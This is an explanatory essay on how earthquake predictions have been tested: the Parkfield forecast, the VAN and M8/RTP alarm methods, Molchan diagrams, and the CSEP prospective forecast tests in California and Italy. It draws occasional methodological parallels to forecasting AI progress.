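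The council's approval in 1985 meant that qualified people had read the argument and found it reasonable. But the model had no record of predicting earthquakes before they happened, and approval could not substitute for one. The approval also helped to concentrate scarce equipment in one rural valley. During the same years, two magnitude 7 earthquakes struck near large Californian populations, in areas with far fewer instruments. This was a real drawback of concentrating the equipment, although nobody could have known beforehand where those earthquakes would be.

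The working group estimated the chance of an earthquake at Parkfield at about 10 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been a 71 percent chance of one by September 2004. The outcome was consistent with this forecast, which was much less dramatic than the original.

### The earthquake of 28 September 2004

When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake finally struck Parkfield, it resembled the expected one in some ways and differed from it in others.

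| Feature | Expected beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of fault | The one that broke in 1966 | The same |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Date | Before 1993 | September 2004 |
| Rupture | Starting in the northwest and running southeast | Starting in the southeast and running mainly northwest |
| Foreshocks | Likely, judging by 1934 and 1966 | None |

The reversed rupture mattered because scientists had designed the warning system around the expected starting point, beneath Middle Mountain at the northwestern end. The lack of foreshocks mattered more. Foreshocks had been a useful warning sign at Haicheng, but the Parkfield monitoring network detected none, not even very small ones, and the warning system never raised an alarm for the earthquake.

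The other instruments recorded nothing unusual either. Before the 1966 earthquake, visitors had noticed fresh cracks along the fault, and an irrigation pipe that crossed it had broken nine hours before the main shock. These reports had raised hopes that the fault might slip slowly before it broke. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reviewed the studies of the 2004 data and reported no statistically significant signal in the measurements of strain, water level, or electric and magnetic fields. One team concluded that the patch where the rupture began was probably less than 30 metres across. Some slow slip could still have escaped detection, since Roeloffs and Langbein had calculated that even 20 centimetres of slip over a square kilometre at depth would be indistinguishable from noise if it took two or three days. But forecasters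 cannot base warnings on a precursor too faint for the densest earthquake-monitoring network in the world to detect.

The earthquake also contradicted two physical models. In one, a fault ruptures once it has built up as much strain as its last earthquake released, but the Parkfield fault had enough strain for another magnitude 6 earthquake long before 2004. A rival model, in which a longer wait leads to a larger earthquake, also failed, because the magnitude was only 6.0 after 38 years.

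### Whether the forecast failed

*Comparison with the forecast*, published by CISN, a network that includes USGS, the state and two universities, says the earthquake fulfilled "some, but not all elements" of the 1985 forecast. It acknowledges that the timing "clearly failed" and attributes the narrow window to how the forecast treated the 1934 earthquake.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, concluded that the prediction had failed because no significant earthquake occurred anywhere near Parkfield during the window. They did not count the 2004 earthquake as a partial success, because it was both late and different in character from the one predicted. They also argued that chance alone made such an earthquake likely. If magnitude 6 earthquakes strike Parkfield at random every 21.9 years on average, there is an 83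 percent chance of at least one in the 38 years after 1966, so an earthquake by 2004 is no evidence that they follow a timetable.

Their other complaint was that the prediction was too vague. Accounts of it differ. Michael and Langbein give the magnitude as 5.5 to 6, while others write "about 6", and the 1966 earthquake measured only 5.6 on the local magnitude scale. USGS starts the window in 1985, but LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* starts it in 1987. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, noted that any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 kilometres would arguably have satisfied at least some of the published descriptions. If a borderline earthquake had struck in 1991, seismologists might still be arguing about whether it counted. But no earthquake during the window came close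 to qualifying, so the vagueness didn't affect the verdict.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the forecast's failure. It would have been a reasonable one if the earthquake had come in 1994, but on Bakun and Lindh's own fit, the chance of waiting until September 2004 was only about one in a thousand. The critics had also identified the forecast's weak point before the deadline.

The lack of an earthquake in the window was strong evidence against the timetable. The chance of this was 5 percent under the timetable and 69 percent under random timing, so the failure shifted the odds towards random timing by a factor of about 14. An earthquake in the window would have shifted the odds towards the timetable by a factor of only about three, because its chance was 95 percent under the timetable and 31 percent under random timing. The evidence was much weaker against a looser model, in which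 earthquakes recur at uneven intervals. That model gave a 67 percent chance of an earthquake, so its odds against random timing roughly halved.

The experiment is easier to defend than the forecast. Bakun and Lindh named a place and a deadline, so everyone could see that they were wrong, which isn't true of most earthquake predictions. They were also right about the place, and the instruments that scientists had kept running there captured what Harris and Arrowsmith called the world's best recorded earthquake to date. Among other things, the recordings showed that the fault moved about as much after the shock as during it, and that the strength of the shaking varied greatly over short distances, which matters to engineers. Tkalčić, in *Parkfield, San Andreas, and the quest for a 'crystal ball'*, remembers bitter disappointment among seismologists but defends the attempt, arguing that people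 who never risk failure don't succeed either.

Bakun himself accepted the result. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005), he, Aagaard and colleagues concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible and recommended improving forecasts of where and how strongly the ground will shake.

### Later models that are harder to refute

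The idea of characteristic earthquakes survived Parkfield, although it also did badly elsewhere. Forecasters had ranked danger zones around the Pacific using a related idea, that a stretch of fault is due for a large earthquake if it has been quiet for a long time. According to Kagan and colleagues, those forecasts did worse than random timing. The great earthquakes off Sumatra in 2004 and Japan in 2011 also broke through several supposed boundaries between fault segments. If Parkfield produced characteristic earthquakes, it should have had more magnitude 6 shocks than expected from Gutenberg and Richter's rule. Instruments recorded no such surplus from 1967 to 2005, even counting the 2004 Parkfield earthquake.

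Jackson and Kagan warned that newer versions of the model would be harder to refute. The versions in official hazard calculations let neighbouring segments affect each other and allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. These additions are reasonable, since faults do interact and nobody knows the true average interval, but every adjustable number also makes it easier to fit the model to an earthquake that would otherwise count against it. In *Comparison with the forecast*, CISN could state that the 2004 earthquake "was not late according to current models", because those models assume that intervals at Parkfield typically vary by 44 percent of their mean. With a mean of 22 years, any interval from about 12 to 32 years is then unremarkable, and even 40 years would not be very surprising. *Updating seismic hazard at Parkfield* fits five different statistical models to the same short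 sequence of earthquakes.

A wider spread is probably more accurate, and Bakun and Lindh would have done better with one. But a forecast that allows for almost any date is nearly impossible to refute at a single site. Kagan and colleagues suggested that supporters of the characteristic earthquake model restate it for a region large enough to produce 15 to 20 relevant earthquakes within a few years, and set the forecast in advance. At Parkfield's average rate, 15 earthquakes would take about 330 years. Kagan and colleagues also praised Stuart Nishenko for stating the Pacific forecasts clearly enough that others could show they were wrong. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), nobody has proposed a new testable version of the characteristic model since the mid-1990s.

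## Two alarm methods and whether their hits beat chance

The Parkfield forecast concerned a single earthquake, so its failure was clear once the deadline had passed. A method that issues dozens of alarms is harder to judge, because some will succeed by luck. Two groups of scientists have issued such alarms for years. In Greece, three physicists said they could predict earthquakes from electric signals in the ground. Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a geophysicist who worked in Moscow and Los Angeles, led a group that looked for warning patterns among smaller earthquakes. Both groups had hits, and critics of both raised the question of how many hits they would have had by chance alone.

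### Comparing misses with the share under alarm

A count of hits means little on its own, because a permanent alarm everywhere would catch every earthquake and never be false. Seismologists therefore compare the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed with the share of the monitored space and time that the alarms covered. A Molchan diagram, named after the geophysicist G. Molchan, plots one against the other. Zechar and Jordan (2008) built a general test on this diagram in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*.

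Never declaring an alarm covers nothing and misses every earthquake, while a permanent alarm covers everything and misses none. On a graph of the share of earthquakes missed against the share covered by alarms, a straight line between these two points shows how random alarms perform on average. With 20 percent coverage, they catch 20 percent of the earthquakes and miss 80 percent. A skilful method should land below the line.

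An alarm over an active fault is more likely to succeed by luck than one over an area with few earthquakes, so testers often measure alarms' coverage by the share of earthquakes expected inside them instead of by their area. By this measure, alarms cover 20 percent if, at past average rates, 20 percent of earthquakes would fall inside them.

Suppose alarms with 20 percent coverage catch four earthquakes out of ten. The method has missed 60 percent, which is well below the line. But the chance of exactly h lucky hits in ten is

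C(10, h) × 0.2^h × 0.8^(10 − h)

where C(10, h) is the number of ways to choose h earthquakes from ten. This gives 10.7 percent for no hits, 26.8 for one, 30.2 for two and 20.1 for three, or about 88 percent altogether. Chance alone therefore produces four or more hits 12 percent of the time. Researchers usually ask for a result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, and here that takes five hits.

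### What counted as a hit for VAN

The Greek technique, the VAN method, is named after the initials of Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Konstantine Nomicos of the University of Athens, who announced it in 1981. They put pairs of electrodes in the ground and recorded slow voltage changes, which they called seismic electric signals. In 1984 they claimed that every sizeable earthquake followed a signal, that no signal occurred without an earthquake following, and that they could work out the earthquake's place and magnitude 6 to 115 hours ahead.

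A single clear miss would refute that claim if everyone agreed on what counted as a miss. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, examined the group's own list of 32 predictions from January 1987 to November 1989. They left out two that gave no magnitude and a third that predicted magnitude 4.3, because its margin of error extended below 4.0, where the Greek catalogue is incomplete. Twenty of the remaining 29 gave two alternative places and magnitudes, and Mulargia and Gasperini accepted either. The predictions gave each place as a distance and compass direction from a recording station, a method accurate only to about 60 kilometres at a distance of 300 kilometres.

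The VAN group had used different tolerances in different tables, so Mulargia and Gasperini tried them all. The number of correct predictions varied greatly with the tolerance. The table below counts any earthquake within 0.7 magnitude units of the prediction.

| Time allowed | Distance allowed | Correct predictions out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 30 km | 1 |
| 22 days | 30 km | 4 |
| 11 days | 120 km | 20 |
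| 22 days | 120 km | 28 |

The same list was 3 percent or 97 percent right, depending on how it was scored. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the region had 547 earthquakes of the sizes that counted, or about one every two days.

Even a stated time limit could be unclear. For one type of signal, the group allowed a delay "of the order of 1 month". It issued such a prediction on 27 April 1987, and the only earthquake that might have matched it came 32 days later. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, left this case out because the rule was too vague to apply. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *Precursor candidacy and validation*, complained of "chronic fuzziness" in the wording of the predictions.

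The critics also suspected the VAN group of adjusting its rules after seeing the earthquakes. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996) denied this, saying that they had published the tolerances before 1987 for all but three of the 29 predictions, and that the exceptions involved a newly observed phenomenon. That fairly answers the charge of inventing tolerances afterwards, but it doesn't settle which published tolerance applied. According to Kagan, the group's 1996 rules still included two distance limits, 30 and 50 kilometres, without specifying which to use. Someone who forecasts "human-level AI" has similar freedom if they can decide later which tests count.

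### The statistical tests of VAN

In 1996 the journal *Geophysical Research Letters* devoted a special issue to the dispute. In *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996) cited four independent studies that had found a success rate far beyond chance. In a 1993 paper, K. Hamada had found that six of 12 predictions were hits and that six of 12 earthquakes had been predicted, and had rejected chance with 99.8 percent confidence. Kagan objected that Hamada had made an exception to the rules. He also pointed out that another favourable study had changed the magnitude limit, alarm length and catalogue before counting four hits and one failure.

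Mulargia and Gasperini had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that chance could explain VAN's hits under every combination of rules. VAN came closest to passing with earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, when it predicted two out of four. They calculated a 17 percent probability of doing at least that well by luck.

The VAN group replied that this test was unfair because it ignored the limited area each prediction covered. *A review on the statistical significance of VAN predictions*, which defends the method, adds that even a perfect method would look poor under the critics' requirements. The objection to the 1992 test is correct. Its formula for chance hits multiplies the number of predictions by the number of earthquakes and by the share of the period that each prediction covers. Distance does not come into it. With 29 predictions, 547 earthquakes and an 11-day limit in a period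 of 1,065 days, it gives

29 × 547 × 11/1065 ≈ 164

expected chance hits. Since only 29 hits were possible, the test would have attributed a perfect record to luck. The 17 percent figure is probably too high for the same reason.

Mulargia and Gasperini earlier made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They simulated predictions at random times, all for magnitude 5.0 and the same spot in western Greece. The simulated predictions did better than the VAN group's real ones.

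Kagan's test also took location into account. He checked 28 of the VAN predictions against the Greek earthquake catalogue, then against a million versions of it that kept each earthquake's place and size but shuffled the dates. Five of the predictions caught a total of seven earthquakes in the real catalogue. The 28 predictions caught an average of 3.26 earthquakes in the shuffled catalogues, and seven or more in 3.6 percent of them. On a Molchan diagram, VAN's alarms covered 9 percent of space and time and missed 81 percent of the 36 eligible earthquakes. Random alarms with the same coverage would have missed 91 percent.

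VAN had passed by the usual 5 percent standard. But when Kagan repeated the test with a USGS catalogue, VAN's predictions matched six earthquakes, and the probability of doing so by chance rose to between 10 and 12 percent. He also thought the group had adjusted its rules to known data, which makes any such percentage too favourable to VAN. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, answered that he had left out several successful predictions. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions*, listed which earthquakes counted as predicted among the main issues in the debate.

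Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *VAN*, held the rules fixed and applied them to other predictions, from 1990 to 1992, changing only the region because the VAN group had reduced its network. They found no significant link between the predictions and later earthquakes. This result deserves more weight than either side's reading of the 1987 to 1989 predictions, because both sides had already used those predictions to argue about what the rules were.

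### How clustering makes the test harder to pass

Mulargia and Gasperini also noticed that VAN predictions matched earlier earthquakes better than later ones. Between 1987 and 1989, 13 earthquakes were followed within 11 days by a VAN prediction for a nearby place. The evidence in their 1992 paper was weak, because only two of the 80 combinations of rules they tried gave a significant result, but the pattern reappeared in the predictions from 1990 to 1992. The pattern matters because anyone who predicts an earthquake soon after another one nearby will correctly predict some aftershocks.

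Kagan tried to remove this advantage by deleting aftershocks from the catalogue and dropping predictions that came soon after earlier ones. Seismologists have no standard way of identifying aftershocks, and the result depended on how strict he was. A mild version left six hits, and the probability of doing as well by luck was 3.3 percent. A stricter version left three hits, and the probability rose to 35 percent.

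Kagan then devised a rival method that needed no electrodes. It declared an alarm around every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. After a magnitude 5.0 shock, for example, the alarm lasted about 15 days and extended about 29 kilometres. This rule also caught seven earthquakes. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the rule used 46 alarms and Kagan had tuned two of its settings by trial and error. Still, it showed that a list of recent earthquakes was enough to match VAN's number of hits.

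*Testing earthquake predictions* tested a similar rule worldwide. After each earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicted another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The test excluded ordinary aftershocks by counting a hit only if no larger earthquake had struck nearby in the previous 21 days. The rule still caught about 5 percent of earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. When the earthquake dates were shuffled, the same predictions did as well less than once in a thousand tries. But shuffling destroys the clustering that the rule exploits. It also keeps the predictions fixed, even though different earthquake dates would have led to different predictions. A better test is to keep the real dates and check whether a method beats a simple rule like this one, just as a weather forecaster should beat a forecast of "the same as today".

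The earlier example shows how much the baseline matters. At long-term average rates, the alarms would be expected to contain 20 percent of earthquakes. But if the forecaster tends to declare alarms where earthquakes have just happened, a clustering model such as ETAS might predict 35 percent.

| Hits out of ten | Chance of at least this many, average rates (20%) | Chance of at least this many, with clustering (35%) |
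|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Five hits are enough to pass with the first baseline, but the second requires seven. Even the second column of percentages makes the forecaster look better than it should, because it treats the ten earthquakes as independent, and clustered earthquakes often fall inside the same alarm. Similarly, someone who forecasts another AI breakthrough just after several have occurred should have to beat a simple rule that predicts more breakthroughs after recent ones.

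### Where the signals came from

Seismologists also doubted that the voltages had anything to do with earthquakes. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, argued that a precursor without statistical support should at least be physically plausible. Its location should be reasonably related to the earthquake's, evidence should link it to stress or strain in the rock, and it should also appear during the earthquake itself. He thought VAN failed all three tests. A related objection was that such signals would fade before reaching distant stations. The VAN group suggested in reply that faults conduct electricity much better than the surrounding rock.

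In 1998 Pham and colleagues matched one of the VAN group's signals to digital radio transmissions from a military base. The VAN group said its criteria already separated such noise from real signals. In 2002 Pham and colleagues traced similar signals to human sources and found that the criteria did not exclude them. The following year, the VAN group reported that human-made signals and the signals it considered real had different statistical patterns over time. Even if that is right, it shows only that some signals aren't radio noise, and the link with earthquakes would still need a separate test.

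The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting reviewed the evidence in 2011. It could not validate VAN's claims, and it judged that the search for useful precursors had so far been unsuccessful. Researchers had reported changes in radon, a radioactive gas in rock, before dozens of earthquakes, but some of those earthquakes were up to a thousand kilometres away or came months later. Among electromagnetic precursors, the commission found magnetic disturbances like one at Corralitos, California, the most convincing. A magnetometer there, 7 kilometres from the epicentre of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, recorded amplitudes about 30 times the normal level three hours before the earthquake. Scientists then installed more magnetometers across California but saw nothing similar in ten years and several large earthquakes. Some now blame a faulty sensor for the Corralitos reading. The commission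 also warned that researchers mostly publish positive results, so nobody knows how often an earthquake comes without the supposed precursor.

By then the VAN group had changed its method. Since 2001 it has used what it calls natural time, which ignores the clock and records only the order of events and their energy. Event k in a series of N gets the time χ = k/N and a weight p equal to its share of the total energy. The group then calculates

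κ = Σpχ² − (Σpχ)²

which measures how widely the energy is spread through the series. A long series of equal events gives 0.083. The group treats 0.070 as a sign that the system is close to a large earthquake, first for the electric signals and then for the small earthquakes that follow them.

The group says this approach identified, in advance, six of the seven earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in its region between 2001 and 2010. It posted one report on 1 February 2008, two weeks before a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, the strongest in Greece for decades. The seismologist Gerassimos Papadopoulos called the reports confusing and said that none of the claimed successes was justified, which the group disputed. In 2018 the group published new tests that it interpreted as showing success far beyond chance. A 2020 review concluded that the method gave too many false positives to be usable, and the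 group replied that the reviewers had misunderstood it. Nobody can place the six-out-of-seven hit rate on a Molchan diagram without the share of space and time under alarm.

### M8 and its very large alarms

Keilis-Borok's group kept better records. Its M8 algorithm declares a "time of increased probability" when it detects unusual changes in the pattern of smaller earthquakes. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, it uses overlapping circles 668 kilometres in radius, each covering about 1.4 million square kilometres, and updates them every six months. An area that large can't be evacuated, but Keilis-Borok argued that slower measures, such as reinforcing high-risk buildings, could still benefit from a long and vague warning.

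According to Sachs, the M8 group issued successful alarms before 42 of 47 target earthquakes over about 25 years, although critics complained of notable misses and too many false alarms. As with VAN, the hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much time and area the alarms covered.

Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, report that the M8 algorithm caught 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.5 in a prospective test from 1992 to 2009. Its alarms covered 32.5 percent of expected earthquakes, so it would have caught about six by chance. The probability of catching ten or more by luck is 3.7 percent, or 6.4 percent if the coverage was at the upper end of its uncertainty. One more earthquake would have changed the 6.4 percent figure to 3.8 percent if M8 caught it, or to 9.4 percent if it didn't.

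This is the best result of any method in this section, and M8 may well have some skill, but the result is fragile. Extending the range to magnitude 8.7 gives 11 hits out of 21 and raises the probability of doing that well by chance to 4.7 percent. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake was above both ranges, so it counted as neither a hit nor a miss. Molchan and Romashkova, who worked at one of Keilis-Borok's institutes, acknowledged that a researcher's choice of weights and boundaries can shift such results in either direction. Their baseline also assumed that earthquakes occur at random times. M8 responds to changes in recent earthquake activity, so comparing it with a clustering model would be a harder test.

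### RTP and the disputed successes of 2003

The group's later algorithm, Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), was designed to give warnings of about nine months. Keilis-Borok, Shebalin and colleagues explained it in *Reverse Detection of Short-Term Earthquake Precursors* using two Californian earthquakes, Landers in 1992 and Hector Mine in 1999. They first searched for chains of small earthquakes that followed each other closely and spread over at least 350 kilometres, and found nine since 1965. Two came shortly before the target earthquakes, and the other seven would have been false alarms. They then checked whether activity around each chain had risen during the previous five years. Keeping only the three chains with the largest rises preserved both successes and left one false alarm.

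This was a retrospective fit of about a dozen adjustable numbers to two earthquakes. In wider retrospective trials in California, Japan and the eastern Mediterranean, the group's method flagged 21 of 23 earthquakes and raised nine false alarms. The group acknowledged that only predictions made in advance could validate the method.

Two such successes seemed to follow almost at once. A magnitude 8 earthquake struck off Hokkaido, Japan, on 25 September 2003, and a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck near San Simeon, California, on 22 December. News agencies around the world reported that the group had predicted both. *Reverse Tracing of Precursors Part II* (Shebalin, 2007) reports that the chain for Japan formed in March and that the group presented it at a conference on 2 July.

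Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, checked what the group had actually written. In July, the group had presented the Japanese chain as a retrospective success for a different earthquake that struck in May, and had given no magnitude range or end date. The Californian warning was a memo to colleagues that described a region as "preparing for a major earthquake", also without a time window. The group had named a place beforehand in each case, but neither prediction had a criterion for deciding whether it had come true.

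The next Californian alarm was much clearer. It predicted an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.4 in part of southern California by 5 September 2004, and received wide publicity. Based on past earthquake rates, it had about a 9 percent chance of success. No such earthquake occurred. The Parkfield earthquake struck 23 days after the deadline and was also too small to count.

An evaluation in 2008 counted only two hits among the some twenty alarms issued by then, and one of those had a 60 percent chance of coming true anyway. Zechar and Zhuang later examined all 29 alarms issued up to 2009. They treated each alarm as a bet of one credit. A false alarm loses the credit, and a hit wins (1 − p)/p credits, where p is the probability that the alarm would succeed if earthquakes occurred at their past average rates. The San Simeon alarm had a p of 2.27 percent, so it would win 43 credits if counted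 as a hit. They scored the alarms twice, once resolving every ambiguity in RTP's favor and once holding the group to its exact words.

| | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms counted | 29 | 26 |
| Hits | 6 | 2 |
| Hits expected at past rates | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Credits won or lost | +84.4 | −4.2 |
| Simulated random gamblers who did better | Under 0.01% | 94% |

RTP therefore looks either excellent or useless, depending on how four disputed alarms are counted. Two of them, San Simeon and an alarm in Japan, account for 80 of the 84 credits in the loose reading. The group declared the Japanese alarm only after the earthquake, because the data had arrived late. Counting it as a prediction is hard to defend, even if the delay was innocent. The strict reading is the better guide, and on that reading RTP had almost exactly as many hits as expected from past rates alone.

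Molchan and Romashkova considered any statistical verdict on RTP premature because there had been so few target earthquakes. That is reasonable if the question is whether RTP has any skill at all, but it also means the early publicity was premature. Bray and Schoenberg note that in prospective tests, alarms of the M8 type, including RTP's, have typically failed to beat simple maps of past earthquake activity.

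The betting score also leaves out misses. Seven of the 14 target earthquakes struck outside every alarm, including the one at L'Aquila in April 2009. Zechar and Zhuang did not penalize RTP for these, because its developers had never said that places without an alarm were safe. They recommended that the developers submit their code to a testing centre, where others could run it unchanged and score it by rules fixed beforehand.

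## Testing earthquake forecasts that were fixed in advance

The disputes over VAN and RTP lasted for years partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a hit. In 2000 the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) formed a working group, Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), to run a competition in which every forecaster accepted the same rules. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) calls it the first competitive test of earthquake forecasts made in advance. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) reports that the organisers wanted rival models because they thought competition would be more useful than a single consensus model.

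### Who held the forecasts

The RELM test covered California and a strip around it from 1 January 2006 to 31 December 2010. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each about 11 kilometres across, and divided each cell into 41 magnitude steps from 4.95 upwards. Modellers had to state how many earthquakes they expected in each of the 314,962 bins. Eight groups submitted 17 forecasts. Most of the expected counts were tiny. One forecast totalled 35.4 earthquakes, an average of about 0.005 per cell.

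This format leaves little to argue about afterwards. Forecasters can't widen an alarm to include a near miss, because they have already given a number for the neighbouring cell. The rules also specified which catalogue would supply the magnitudes, and all the models were tested against the same earthquakes.

RELM became the pattern for a wider programme, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). According to *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012), CSEP evaluates forecasts for California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the western Pacific and the globe, over periods of five years, three months or one day.

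A five-year forecast is a fixed table of numbers, so a testing centre only has to store it. A daily forecast has to respond to the previous day's earthquakes, and modellers who sent in new numbers each morning could change their method without anyone noticing. CSEP therefore asked for their code. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in California. The centre tested each group's code on two separate machines, then ran it daily on a third without the modellers' involvement. All the models received the same earthquake catalogue, could use only earthquakes from before the new forecast began at midnight, and kept their parameters fixed throughout. Zechar and Zhuang had recommended this arrangement to RTP's developers.

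Some days have no forecast in the database, and four models had two conflicting forecasts on file for the same day. When researchers who later checked the files couldn't tell which was right, they kept the newer one. These lapses hardly matter because the database holds more than 50,000 forecasts.

People who forecast AI could get much of the same protection with little effort by registering their forecasts with someone who has no stake in the result.

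### The count test

The simplest CSEP test asks whether the total number of earthquakes was plausible under the forecast. If a model's forecast is λ earthquakes, the chance of exactly n is

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Suppose the forecast is 10 earthquakes and 18 occur. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of at least 18 is 1.4 percent. A forecast fails the test if the chance of a count at least that high, or at least that low, is below 2.5 percent, so this one fails. It would have passed with any count from 4 to 17.

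The formula wrongly assumes that earthquakes occur independently. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which measures how widely the counts scatter, equals the mean. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) counted Italian earthquakes in 20 successive five-year periods. The mean was 8.55, but the variance was 23.73. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the Poisson distribution's 95 percent range, where one would be normal. A forecast with exactly the right long-term average for Italy would therefore still fail the test too often.

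One remedy is to delete aftershocks, as one class of the RELM test did, but modellers disagree about which earthquakes are aftershocks. Another is to use the negative binomial distribution, which has a second adjustable number for the scatter. If the scatter is as large relative to the mean as it was in Italy, the chance of 18 or more earthquakes when 10 are expected rises from 1.4 percent to about 9 percent. The same forecast would then pass with any count from 2 to 22.

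Whether a model passes can depend on the distribution used in the test. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested 21 daily models with both distributions. Two passed the Poisson test and 20 passed the negative binomial test. The negative binomial test accepts a wider range of earthquake counts, which is more realistic but also makes it easier to pass. One model that passed had overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44 percent.

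As a better solution, Werner and colleagues suggested letting each modeller state the whole range of possible counts instead of only the average. Newer CSEP tests allow this by accepting thousands of simulated earthquake catalogues from each model.

### Tests of location and magnitude

To test location, the centre rescales the forecast so that its total matches the number of earthquakes that occurred, so a model doesn't fail twice for the same error. The centre then scores how much probability the forecast gave to the cells where earthquakes struck, using logarithms as in the log score. It simulates 10,000 sets of earthquakes from the forecast and scores those the same way. The forecast fails if the real earthquakes score worse than about 95 percent of the simulated sets.

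A model can fail this test because of one earthquake. Before the Italian experiment had produced results, Werner and colleagues tried the tests on past earthquakes. Two related forecasts gave about half of Italy's cells a rate of roughly one in 100 million. Both failed because a magnitude 5.4 earthquake had struck in one of those cells, north of Sicily. A uniform map, which gives every cell the same rate, would have given that cell about one in a thousand. To match the uniform map overall, each forecast had to beat it by an average factor of 3.6 on the other nine earthquakes of the period.

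Italy's reference model for earthquake hazard did worse still in one ten-year period. It gave a rate of zero to earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in part of western Sicily, where one of magnitude 6.4 had killed several hundred people in 1968. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for that. But the modellers had calibrated six of the 12 forecasts, including this one, on the wrong magnitude scale, which may explain the zero. The rehearsal was useful for catching such clerical errors, which can make a forecast fail even if the theory behind it is sound.

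The magnitude test works like the location test, but it rarely distinguishes between the models. Nearly all of them take their magnitudes from Gutenberg and Richter's rule, so they tend to pass or fail together.

### Comparing two models directly

Passing or failing a test is a poor way to rank models. A vague forecast may pass because it rules out little, while a sharper one may fail even though it gave more probability to what happened. Bray and Schoenberg point out that one model in the RELM test had the highest likelihood of the five in its group but the worst result on the overall likelihood test. That test compared each model with its own simulations instead of with the other models.

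*On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (Molchan, 2011) shows that the same data can reject each of two forecast maps in favour of the other. This can happen when the maps are identical except that two cells, one with a high rate and one with a low rate, have their rates swapped, and equal numbers of earthquakes fall in the two cells. Molchan also objected that CSEP used far too many cells for so few earthquakes, and recommended merging the cells into larger zones.

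A better measure for ranking is the information gain per earthquake. To compare model A with model B, let a and b be the rates they gave to the bin in which an earthquake occurred. If N earthquakes occurred, and the models' total forecasts were A and B, then

gain = (1/N) × Σ ln(a/b) − (A − B)/N

with the sum taken over all N earthquakes. If both totals are equal and A always gave twice the rate that B did, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. The second term stops modellers from winning by raising every number. Suppose B's total was exactly right and A simply doubles all of B's rates. A gains 0.69 per earthquake from the first term and loses 1 from the second, so it ends up 0.31 behind.

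### A smoothed map wins in California

Thirty-one earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the RELM region during the five years. The entrants had based their forecasts on very different data and methods, including satellite measurements of ground strain, the slip rates of known faults and simulations of friction. The winning forecast, known as HKJ, was based on where small earthquakes had already happened. Agnès Helmstetter made it with Yan Kagan and David Jackson, who had criticised VAN and the Parkfield forecast. They took the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and spread each one over the surrounding area, less widely where earthquakes were close together. HKJ was the forecast that totalled 35.4 earthquakes.

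HKJ's win needs some qualification. UC Davis' *Assessing California earthquake forecasts*, a press release from a competing team's university, reported that HKJ gave the highest average probability to the 22 affected cells but did less well when forecasts were compared by how often they gave a cell the highest probability. The 31 earthquakes were also far from independent. Five of them fell in a single cell, and Sachs and colleagues regarded eight as almost certain aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Mexico, about 50 kilometres south of the border, in April 2010.

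Halfway through the test, with 12 earthquakes recorded, HKJ was already leading. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) introduced an updated version of the HKJ map. The update did worse than the original on those 12 earthquakes, giving them, on average, 83 percent of the probability that the original had. With so few earthquakes, the difference could easily be luck.

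The next round of tests showed why seismologists insist on new data. Researchers multiplied HKJ by other RELM forecasts to make 16 hybrids, and tuned them on the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. Five were significantly better than HKJ on those same earthquakes. Some gains were about 0.25 per earthquake, and one in southern California was above 0.5, which is equivalent to giving each earthquake 65 percent more probability. Bayona, Savran and colleagues then tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020 (*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, 2022). None was significantly better than HKJ. The hybrids for southern California had been tuned on a busy period and forecast about 44 earthquakes per decade, but only 13 or 16 occurred, depending on the exact region.

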